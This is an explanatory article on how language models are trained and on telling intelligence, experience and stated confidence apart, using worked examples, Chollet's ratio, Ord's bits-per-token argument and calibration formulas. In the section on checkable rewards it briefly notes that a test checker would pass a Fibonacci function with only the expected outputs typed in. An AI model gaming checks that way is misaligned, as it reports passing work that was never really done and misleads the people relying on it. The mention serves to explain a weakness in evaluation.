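# Intelligence, Experience and Confidence in Language Models

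## How a language model is trained and what the three words refer to

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. By repeating this step, it can answer questions, write code and work through mathematics problems. Developers compare models largely by their scores on standard tests, which show how many answers were right but not how the model reached them. Many models will also give a figure for how sure they are when asked. People describe all this with three everyday words that are easy to confuse: intelligence, experience and confidence.

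Suppose two models take the same mathematics test of 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A's developers trained it on thousands of near-copies of the questions, with the names or numbers changed. Model B's training data contained no such copies. Each model prints "95% sure" beside every answer, right or wrong.

The two models have the same competence on this test. Competence here means how often a model succeeds at a stated kind of task under stated conditions, whatever the source of the success. The models differ in experience, which means everything that went into training them. Reasoning capacity is the ability to solve problems whose solutions a model did not learn beforehand. B's 70 right answers are evidence that it has some, because it had no near-copies of the problems to draw on. A's 70 right answers don't show whether it has a lot or almost none. On 100 new problems that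 were equally hard but unlike anything in its training data, A might solve 65 or 20. Below, "intelligence" means reasoning capacity unless a source defines it otherwise.

Models A and B both state 95% confidence in each of 100 answers, and both get 70 right. If that confidence were accurate, about 95 of the answers would be right, so both models are overconfident by the same amount, although their training had little in common. Because the stated confidence is the same for every answer, it doesn't help identify the 30 wrong ones.

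None of the three words implies that a model feels anything. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list "learn", "forget" and "guess" among the human words that people apply to models, and ask readers to treat them as "merely a convenient shorthand". "Experience" is similar shorthand for a model's training history, and leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the model. "Confidence" refers to a number that someone computes from the model's probabilities or that the model writes in its output.

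### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 German words of the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *How models are made*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, gives the vocabulary size of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, as 50,257.

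The model itself is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. The numbers by which those units multiply their inputs are the weights, and training consists of adjusting them. When text goes in, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

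$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising $e$ to each of these gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

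That 0.44 is the probability that the text continues with "all", not the probability that a statement is true. The two probabilities are close after a prompt such as "The square root of 4 is", where one short token is the right answer, but they differ more when a correct answer could be worded in many ways. Methods for deriving confidence in an answer from token probabilities try to address this difficulty.

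To write text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again. Jurafsky and Martin note that always picking the most probable token produces generic and often repetitive text. So developers usually have the software sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. In the example, it draws "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8%. The software can also divide every logit by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it reaches 95%. At 10 the four words are almost equally probable.

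Because a language model samples its answers, it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Its competence is therefore a frequency, which depends on the temperature and on how many attempts the tester allows. Lowering the temperature makes the model's output look surer without changing its weights or what it learned, so a higher probability doesn't necessarily mean greater ability.

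### Pre-training

The weights start out useless and get most of their content from pre-training. Jurafsky and Martin compare pre-training to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950, in which one player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and the other corrects each miss. A program feeds the model a passage, and at every position the model computes probabilities for the next token. The program then calculates a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Models like it get most of their tokens from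 the web.

Pre-training can give a model facts, memorised solutions and general methods. To assign a high probability to the name at the end of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf", the model must have stored the fact, since no calculation would produce it. It could predict the 2 at the end of "The square root of 4 is 2" either because it has seen the sentence often or because it has learned some procedure for finding square roots. The penalty is the same in both cases, and training does not record which one produced the prediction.

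Pretraining also produces the first version of both kinds of confidence. The model learns to assign probabilities to tokens, and it learns the phrases people use when they are sure or unsure of something, as it does any other text.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. This is not quite the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the later stages of training, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Anyone testing a base model has to allow for this, because the model may have learned the answer and still fail a test that expects a short reply in a set format.

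### Training on examples and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to carry out an instruction instead of adding more text of the same kind. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a good response, such as a Spanish sentence to translate and its English translation, and continue training the model on them. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the penalty. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the exact choice of tasks may matter little, because the model seems to learn to follow instructions in general.

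Fine-tuning examples are also part of a model's experience, though a tiny part. They could add some reasoning ability if the responses spell out methods, and some recall if they resemble the test questions. Their effect on stated confidence is easier to see. If the example answers all sound certain, the model will learn to sound certain too, whether or not its own answers are likely to be right.

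Many developers next train the model on preferences. They take two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred, and adjust the weights to make the preferred response more probable. The preferred response may be false. In one public dataset, the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie begins "I don't really know" and then claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. The rejected answer was "Yes." Such comparisons can change how a model expresses doubt, but they reward what the rater liked, so the doubt it expresses may or may not match how often it is right.

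### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training program rewards some of them. The most important version for mathematics and code is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the attempts automatically. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a check that compares the answer with the known one in mathematics, or runs a test suite in code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes the three later kinds of training by what they teach. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste according to a learned judge, and checkable rewards teach judgment according to a program.

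In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out the primes, adds them one at a time and puts 77 in a marked box at the end. A short program extracts the contents of the box, compares them with 77 and returns a reward of 1. The reward does not depend on how the model reached 77. In a coding example, the model has to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, and the checker tests it on three inputs. A correct function passes, but so would one with only the three expected values typed into it.

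The second large component of a model's experience is reinforcement-learning practice. The model samples several answers to each question in a set, the program adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more probable, and the cycle repeats on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning normally goes through its data once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, makes hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. It can still take much less computing than pre-training. For DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in January 2025, it took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training the base model. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning's share of computing has since grown a great deal.

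Researchers disagree about whether practice of this kind adds reasoning capacity. Some think it makes reliable what the base model already did occasionally, while others think long practice teaches methods the base model did not have. Lambert has long argued for a broader version of the first view, which he calls the elicitation theory, in which base models have a lot of latent ability that later training draws out. He now thinks the theory probably holds only for light training recipes, and no longer for frontier models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. A higher score after training is consistent with both views, but it could also mean that the practice problems resembled the test.

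*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the reward signal arrives once, at the end, and shows success or failure without locating the mistake. Unless the developers build in something more, the reward also does not depend on any confidence the model states. A wrong answer of 76 earns 0 whether the model adds "95% sure" or "40% sure", so the reward does not directly push the stated number towards the model's true chance of being right. Token probabilities do change, because training makes rewarded answers more probable, but they are not guaranteed to match the model's success rate on new questions.

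### Chain of thought

The running sums in the prime-number example are a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Developers first got models to write one by putting worked solutions in the prompt. Many models now do so by default because they were trained with reinforcement learning, and on a hard problem the text can run to thousands of tokens.

Writing out steps helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. To go straight from the question to "77", the network must do the whole sum before it writes anything. If it writes "2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10" and so on, each step is a small addition. A model's competence can therefore depend on whether the tester lets it write out steps, and how many. Neither the written steps nor examples in a user's prompt change the weights, so they do not count as experience in the sense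 used here, though both can change the answer.

A chain of thought is sometimes evidence of reasoning, but a model can also reproduce a familiar solution with all of its steps, because much of the mathematics in training data includes them. The checker in the prime-number example would not detect this, because it checks only the final boxed answer.

### What a test score leaves open

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers train models on data from the web, where many tests are posted, including MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Some tests are made from material that models learn from anyway. SWE-bench, a coding test, takes its tasks from popular public software projects. A model's score on a contaminated test overstates how well it would do on questions it has not seen.

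Model A's near-copies are a less clear-cut case. Training on them is like working through old exam papers, which isn't cheating. If every future question resembles the practice ones, A's 70% is a fair forecast of its performance, but it is not a reliable measure of general mathematical ability. How much a near-copy inflates a score depends on how closely it matches the test question, and there is no agreed point at which practising a skill becomes rehearsing the test.

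The table lists what each step could contribute, based on how the step works. Experiments are needed to measure how large each contribution is in real models.

| Step | Experience | Reasoning capacity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Most of the text a model ever learns from, possibly with test questions in it | General methods, where they help to predict text | The first token probabilities, and the language of certainty and doubt |
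| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | Methods that the examples spell out | A habitual tone |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses | Little by design | Whatever tone the raters prefer |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Many rewarded attempts at the same problems | More dependable use of methods, perhaps new ones | Higher probability on rewarded answers; no direct check on stated numbers |
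| Chain of thought | None, since the weights stay fixed | Room to apply a method step by step | More text for a stated number to depend on |

A test score combines recalled answers with worked-out ones. If model A scores 70, it might have recalled 60 answers and worked out 10, or recalled 10 and worked out 60. It might also have recalled a method and applied it to new numbers, which falls somewhere between the two. Full access to the training data would help distinguish these cases, and Jurafsky and Martin list outsiders' ability to check for overlap with a test among the benefits of fully open models. But access would not settle the question, because a near-copy of a test question in the data proves only that A could have recalled the answer, and A might still have worked it out.

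## Defining intelligence apart from experience

Psychologists had trouble separating intelligence from experience in people before anyone tried to do it with computers. Intelligence tests have long included both vocabulary questions, which favour people who have read a lot, and puzzles made of unfamiliar shapes, which favour people who can work things out on the spot. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that general intelligence has two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to deal with new situations in which earlier learning gives no particular advantage. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and habits of judgement that people build up by applying their fluid intelligence to particular subjects.

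In people, knowledge and intelligence tend to go together, because everybody has limited time to learn. Someone who picked up a large vocabulary from twenty years of ordinary reading was probably quick at working out what words meant. The same inference is much weaker for a language model. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B. A model trained on that much text could know a great deal and still reason badly.

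Later psychologists extended Cattell's scheme into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes its three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory.

### Separate scores for knowledge and reasoning

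Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the theory to score AI systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and they divide it into ten abilities worth 10% each. One is General Knowledge, meaning what most well-educated people know or have had the chance to learn. Another is On-the-Spot Reasoning, the flexible control of attention to solve new problems "without relying exclusively on previously learned schemas", which allows some use of earlier learning.

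They scored GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| of which deduction | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| of which induction (finding the rule behind some examples) | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| of which theory of mind (working out what someone else believes) | 2% | 0% | 2% |
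| of which planning | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| of which adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback) | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Knowledge rose by one point and reasoning by seven. Knowledge had little room left to rise, so the changes alone don't show that the two abilities are independent. GPT-4 had most of the knowledge but almost none of the reasoning, which is better evidence that a model can have one without much of the other. Scores are given in whole points, though, so a model with some partial ability could still score zero.

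The abilities also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that theory-of-mind questions need general knowledge as well as reasoning, and that advanced mathematics needs reasoning as well as mathematical skill. In one of their examples, a model must judge whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside, knows about the mould. To answer, it has to know that the can is opaque.

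According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), psychologists developed the theory underlying the scheme over the course of a century without AI in mind, but the weights, the pass mark and the adaptation of the tests to machines are recent, discretionary choices. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

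A more serious problem is that a question counts as "on the spot" only for someone who hasn't practised it. The task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and are told only whether each card was right. The test is decades old, and a model may have read many descriptions of how it works. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. These changes reduce the effect of experience but don't measure it.

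### Chollet's ratio

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed including experience in the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he objected to giving machines human intelligence tests, because the designers of those tests assume that nobody practises for them. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve the geometric analogy puzzles found in such tests. In Chollet's view, Evans had solved the puzzles himself and then written the solution as code.

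Chollet also thinks that tests of general ability in AI should leave out crystallized abilities such as reading and writing, which he considers hard to tell apart from skills. A system that learns efficiently should acquire them easily. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing 10% of their total score because they want to know whether a system matches an educated adult.

Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided that the skills are valuable and the tasks involve some uncertainty. Priors are whatever the system contains before training on the task begins. His formula is:

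$$\text{Intelligence} = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is how much we value that skill. $C$ is a possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. The average is over all tasks in a chosen range. The fraction contains the difficulty of generalisation ($GD$), the priors ($P$) and the experience ($E$).

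Chollet measures all three in lengths of computer programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task at the required level, and $H(S)$ its length. $H(S \mid X)$ is the number of bits needed to write $S$ for someone who already has $X$. If $M_0$ is the system before training, $M_t$ is the system at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the data it receives at that step, then:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)} \qquad E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \left[H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t)\right]$$

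So $P$ is the share of the solution that the system starts with, and $E$ is the share that the training data supply. Only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system adds to $E$. The difficulty of generalisation is

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, M_0)}{H(S)}$$

where $S_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. $GD$ is the share of the solution still missing after you have the original system and a perfect grasp of the examples. It is 0 if a program that handles the training examples also handles the test, and it approaches 1 if the examples hardly help.

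Take models A and B again, which both scored 70 out of 100, A after training on near-copies of the questions and B without any. Suppose that the shortest program scoring 70% is 1,000 bits long and that both models start with 100 of those bits, so $P = 0.1$ for each. A's near-copies supply another 800 bits, which makes $E = 0.8$ and leaves 100 bits uncovered, so $GD = 0.1$. B's training contains general mathematics that supplies 400 bits, so $E = 0.4$ and $GD = 0.5$. With one task, a value of 1, and training that always reaches 70%:

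$$A = 0.7 \times \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.08 \qquad B = 0.7 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.70$$

B's figure is nine times A's, although their test scores are equal. Near-copies lower A's figure in two ways, by adding to its experience and by making the test an easier generalisation. If A had needed to see everything three times to learn it, $E$ would be 2.4 and A's figure would drop to about 0.03. Chollet treats information as new until the system has absorbed it, so repetition after that point adds nothing to $E$.

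Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar comparison with people in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks AI models are a more extreme version of the first. The second student would also score higher on Chollet's ratio, though by much less than a factor of 100, because the ratio counts information rather than hours and the first student probably learned little new in the later thousands of hours. The comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence about models.

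Nobody can calculate these figures for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task and developers usually keep the full contents of a model's training secret. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research. He thinks it is impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He also recommends tests that require only what he believes people are born with, such as a sense of objects, other agents' goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He built ARC (later called ARC-AGI), a set of puzzles with coloured grids, on that principle.

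It is also unclear what the "system" is for a language model. Chollet separates an intelligent system from the skill program it produces, and his example of an intelligent system is a procedure that trains neural networks. On that reading, the intelligence belongs to the training process, and the finished network is a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence. But a trained language model can also pick up a new rule from a few examples in a prompt, so one can treat the model itself as the system and everything in its weights as priors. Reasoning capacity is closer to this second reading, because it concerns how a trained model handles problems whose solutions it hasn't learned. On either reading, a model gets little credit for giving answers it already holds.

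*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. Most people would call someone intelligent who learns slowly but reasons very well about what they have learned. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and his ratio is still useful for the narrower purpose of explaining why two equal scores can deserve different interpretations.

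### Two kinds of training as two kinds of experience

The ratio treats a bit of information the same whatever its source, but pre-training and reinforcement learning supply information in very different ways. Suppose a 2,000-token solution to an algebra problem appears in a model's pre-training data. The model gets 2,000 corrections, one for each token, and learns to imitate the writer's method, including the digressions and mistakes.

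In reinforcement learning, the model writes the 2,000 tokens itself and gets a single reward at the end. If the answer is right, a pointless detour in the third line becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem, though the detour should become less common over many attempts.

Other people's text can contain a step that the model would never have taken, while the model's own attempts contain only steps it already gives some probability. If it finds the right method once in 10,000 attempts and the developers sample 16 attempts per question, the method will turn up on about one question in 600, and on the other questions there will be nothing to reward. But the model's attempts are in a style it can easily reproduce, and they can include solutions that no person has written down.

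Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton reserve the word "experience" for the second kind. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines it as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and calls text written by people "human data". They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of useful human text is running out. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

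Their "era of experience" also goes well beyond reinforcement learning on sets of mathematics problems. They want agents to learn in one continuous stream over months or years, whereas current models usually answer a question and carry little or nothing over to the next. They also want rewards grounded in real-world consequences. A cake recipe, for example, would be rewarded based on how someone who baked the cake said it tasted, rather than on an expert's prejudgement from reading the recipe.

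Existing models did not learn in this continuous way. The scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues has a category for storing new memories over the long term, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 0% on it.

Silver and Sutton distinguish experience from human data, but they say in a footnote that the two "are not exact opposites". A dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. The broader sense of experience, everything the model's weights were trained on, is more useful for interpreting test scores, because a model can do well on a familiar question whether the question appeared in someone else's text or in the model's own practice.

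| Source of information | Experience as training of the weights | Chollet's experience | Silver and Sutton's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by people, used in pre-training | Yes | Only the relevant and new part | No |
| The model's own rewarded attempts | Yes | Only the relevant and new part | Yes |
| Feedback within one session, with fixed weights | No | Only the relevant and new part | Yes |

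### How much information each kind of training supplies

The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to quantify the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) by comparing how much a model can learn from each token it processes. He measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

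Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token at the start of pre-training. Once it knows how common each token is, the maximum is about 11 bits. Late in pre-training, the surrounding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits. He checks this against GPT-4. If GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ weights, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, it has room for about 3 bits per token. This check is rough because those sizes are estimates.

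A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. Training on problems that the model nearly always solves, or nearly always fails, therefore supplies very little. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard mathematics problem. That gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than pre-training. For software tasks in which an attempt runs to a million tokens, it is less than a millionth of a bit per token. He summarises the gap as a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

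Reinforcement learning has produced big improvements in mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow subjects in depth, while pre-training teaches almost everything people write about. DeepMind's early game-playing agents reached superhuman levels through reinforcement learning, but training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another. The company's superhuman Go player couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord expects that as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, models will improve on the subjects they practise and show fewer unexpected new abilities elsewhere.

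Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. His numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, which supplies more than one bit per attempt. Some information is also more useful than other information. For example, a model gains very little from learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

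The strongest reply builds on the last weakness. Chollet's $E$ counts only information relevant to the task. Pre-training supplies a huge number of bits about pastry shops, football results and spelling, and most of them would add nothing to $E$ for a mathematics task. Almost every reward in mathematics practice, however, is relevant. If one pre-training bit in 1,000 were relevant to the task, the 30,000-fold gap would shrink to 30-fold.

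A related reply is that a small amount of information can change how a model uses a large amount of knowledge. Suppose a pre-trained model has learned ten methods for solving integrals but chooses badly among them. A rule for choosing a method, and for abandoning one that isn't working, might take very few bits to state and could still improve the model's score on integration problems enormously. Nobody knows how many bits good reasoning requires, so a low rate of information doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds little reasoning capacity.

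AI companies wouldn't use so much computing on reinforcement learning if it were nearly useless, as some people also point out. But this only shows that the training helps with tasks the companies care about, which Ord predicts, so it doesn't count against his claim about breadth. We need experiments that compare models before and after the training to learn whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable.

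### The claim that language models are mostly crystallized

The online essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* applies Cattell's terms to language models. It argues that training is very good at building crystallized intelligence out of patterns in data, which makes models skilful at many tasks, but that their fluid intelligence is very weak compared with that of a person equally skilled at those tasks. The author once thought that a model with a human-level score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, would amount to AGI, but models reached that level and remained mediocre at many other things.

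On one account, language models are more than parrots, and intelligence falls on a sliding scale from crystallized to fluid. At the crystallized end are shallow rules of thumb that work in one kind of situation. At the fluid end is a deep understanding of the world that lets someone tackle any problem and invent new tools and concepts along the way. Roughly, the more kinds of task a learned pattern helps with, the more fluid it is. "Control the centre" helps in most games of chess, while "check whether your assumptions still hold" helps almost anywhere.

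If the claim is right, models will improve mainly where companies can find or generate training data. Mathematics and code are easy because programs can check the answers. Biology is harder because experiments are slow and expensive. The author gives only about a 20% probability that this will seriously slow AI progress. Models could be mostly crystallized and still improve quickly, for instance by speeding up the research that leads to a better design, so the 20% is not the probability that they are mostly crystallized.

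The essay also contains evidence against its thesis. Language models play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, fairly well without special training, and they do well on ARC-AGI puzzles that they presumably haven't seen. They have also become much better at chess since 2023, although the amount of chess in their pre-training data probably hasn't changed much. They do better when they can think for longer, which wouldn't happen if they were only looking up answers.

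All of these points except the last, about longer thinking, rely on a guess about what the developers trained on. If a company added chess to its reinforcement learning, for example, the improvement at chess could come from practice. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a model may also need many tokens to write out a procedure it has memorized.

The author proposes tests that would be harder to pass from memory. One is a chess variant in which controlling the centre is a bad idea, so the usual advice leads to defeat. Another is to remove a principle from a model's weights and see whether the model can work it out again. Models used to fail a simple version of the first test, in which a detail of a familiar riddle was reversed and they answered the original. They have only recently started to notice the change. People fall into such traps too, and the author isn't sure what a fair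 comparison would be.

### A difference of degree

A more basic objection is that "crystallized" and "fluid" may not name two different things in a language model. Training adjusts a single set of weights, and the model uses those weights both to recall a date and to work out a sum. It has no separate store of facts and no separate reasoning engine.

Intelligence and experience can be defined separately even when they share the same weights. An ordinary computer can keep a multiplication table and a multiplication program in the same memory. They still differ in what they can do with new inputs, because only the program can compute a product that isn't in the table.

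A bigger problem is that knowledge and procedure are hard to separate. A model that answers 7 × 8 = 56 almost certainly recalled it. When it multiplies 4,817 by 3,926, it probably hasn't seen the product, but it can apply the method taught in school, which it learned from text. To do the same in base 7, it has to adapt the method. Given a made-up operation and two examples, it has to discover a rule. There is no obvious point in this sequence where recall stops and reasoning starts, and even in the last case the model uses what it learned about numbers.

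Chollet accepts that some of these boundaries are fluid. He considers the difference between knowledge and strategies for learning partly subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. His formula doesn't need a sharp boundary, since $GD$ can take any value from 0 to 1. In the multiplication sequence it would start near 0 and rise. He also describes generalisation as a spectrum. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations within a wide area, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task.

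*Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) sorts chess positions by how close they are to what a model's training data is likely to contain, and uses a chess program to judge the model's moves. This makes it possible to see how play changes as positions get further from that data, without having to label any single move as recall or reasoning.

To see what such a scale adds, suppose testers write 300 equally hard problems, with 100 close to a model's training data, 100 further away and 100 very far away.

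| Model | Close | Further | Very far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 45 | 150 |

Both models solve half the problems, so they are equally competent on the whole set. But C's success depends heavily on familiarity and D's hardly does, which is good evidence that D has more reasoning capacity. This inference holds even though nobody can say which of C's 90 correct answers in the first group came from memory.

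Distance from training isn't a single quantity, because a question can be familiar in some ways and new in others. It might be an old puzzle with new names, or an ordinary word problem that needs an unusual method. It is also hard to vary this distance while keeping difficulty constant, because rare kinds of problem are often harder for people too. And the developers may have seen a test even if the model hasn't. Chollet calls generalisation "developer-aware" when the situation is new to both the model and its developers. If a company studies a test and then trains a model on practice problems that teach the skills the test requires, every test question can be new to the model while the kind of question is thoroughly familiar.

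Others define crystallized intelligence as how well a system does with very little computation, and fluid intelligence as how much it gains from thinking longer. This is easy to measure by running the same model with and without a chain of thought. But gaining from longer thinking is not quite the same as being able to reason about new problems. A model that writes out a memorised proof line by line gains a lot from the extra tokens with very little reasoning, while a model that recognises a new pattern at once gains nothing from them. How far a problem is from the training data is harder to measure, but it is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a model can reason or has only seen the question before.

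## Defining confidence and how it can differ from competence

A model's confidence is a number that should show how likely a single answer is to be correct, while its competence describes its performance over many answers. Researchers can compute confidence from token probabilities or from repeated answers to the same question, or they can ask the model how sure it is. These methods can disagree, with one giving 40% and another 85% for the same question, so calling a model "confident" means little without stating the method.

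### One option among four

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Suppose the network gives logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 to the tokens A, B, C and D. Raising $e$ to each logit gives 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. If the software picks A, the confidence is the probability of the chosen option:

$$c = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{54.6}{65.7} = 0.83$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives option A of a multiple-choice question a probability of 83%, B 11%, C 4% and D 2%. At a temperature of 2, the software halves every logit before computing the probabilities, and A falls to 58%, with 21% for B, 13% for C and 8% for D. A is still the most probable option, so if the software always picks that option, the model's answers and competence don't change, but its confidence drops by 25 points. Developers use this to correct a model's confidence after training,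 by finding the temperature at which its probabilities best match the share of sample questions it answers correctly.

The probability of the chosen option ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Entropy takes in all of it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability. With four options, it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when they are equally probable, so higher entropy means lower confidence. In the example, it is 0.86 bits at a temperature of 1 and 1.60 bits at a temperature of 2. Two questions can have the same top probability but different entropies. If the top option has 58% and one other option has the remaining 42%, the entropy is 0.98 bits. If the three other options share the 42% equally, it is 1.65 bits.

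### Wording and meaning

An open question has no list of options, and the answer may run to many tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Every extra token makes the product smaller. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give 35%, so a full sentence usually looks less confident than a single word with the same content. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers take the $n$th root of the product, which is the length-normalised probability:

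$$P_{\text{norm}} = P(y \mid x)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

For the ten-token answer this gives 90%. But easy tokens can hide a doubtful one. Suppose an eight-token answer says which town someone was born in. Seven tokens are routine words with a probability of 99% each, and the town has a probability of 20%. The length-normalised probability is 81%, although the town is the only part anyone would want to check.

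Both versions also measure confidence in the wording as well as in the claim. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia can give four replies: "Canberra" with a probability of 40%, "It's Canberra" with 25%, "The capital is Canberra" with 20%, and "Sydney" with 15%. The most probable reply has a probability of only 40%, but the replies that name Canberra total 85%. A model that had learned to answer in one fixed style would show a much higher token probability without knowing anything more about Australia.

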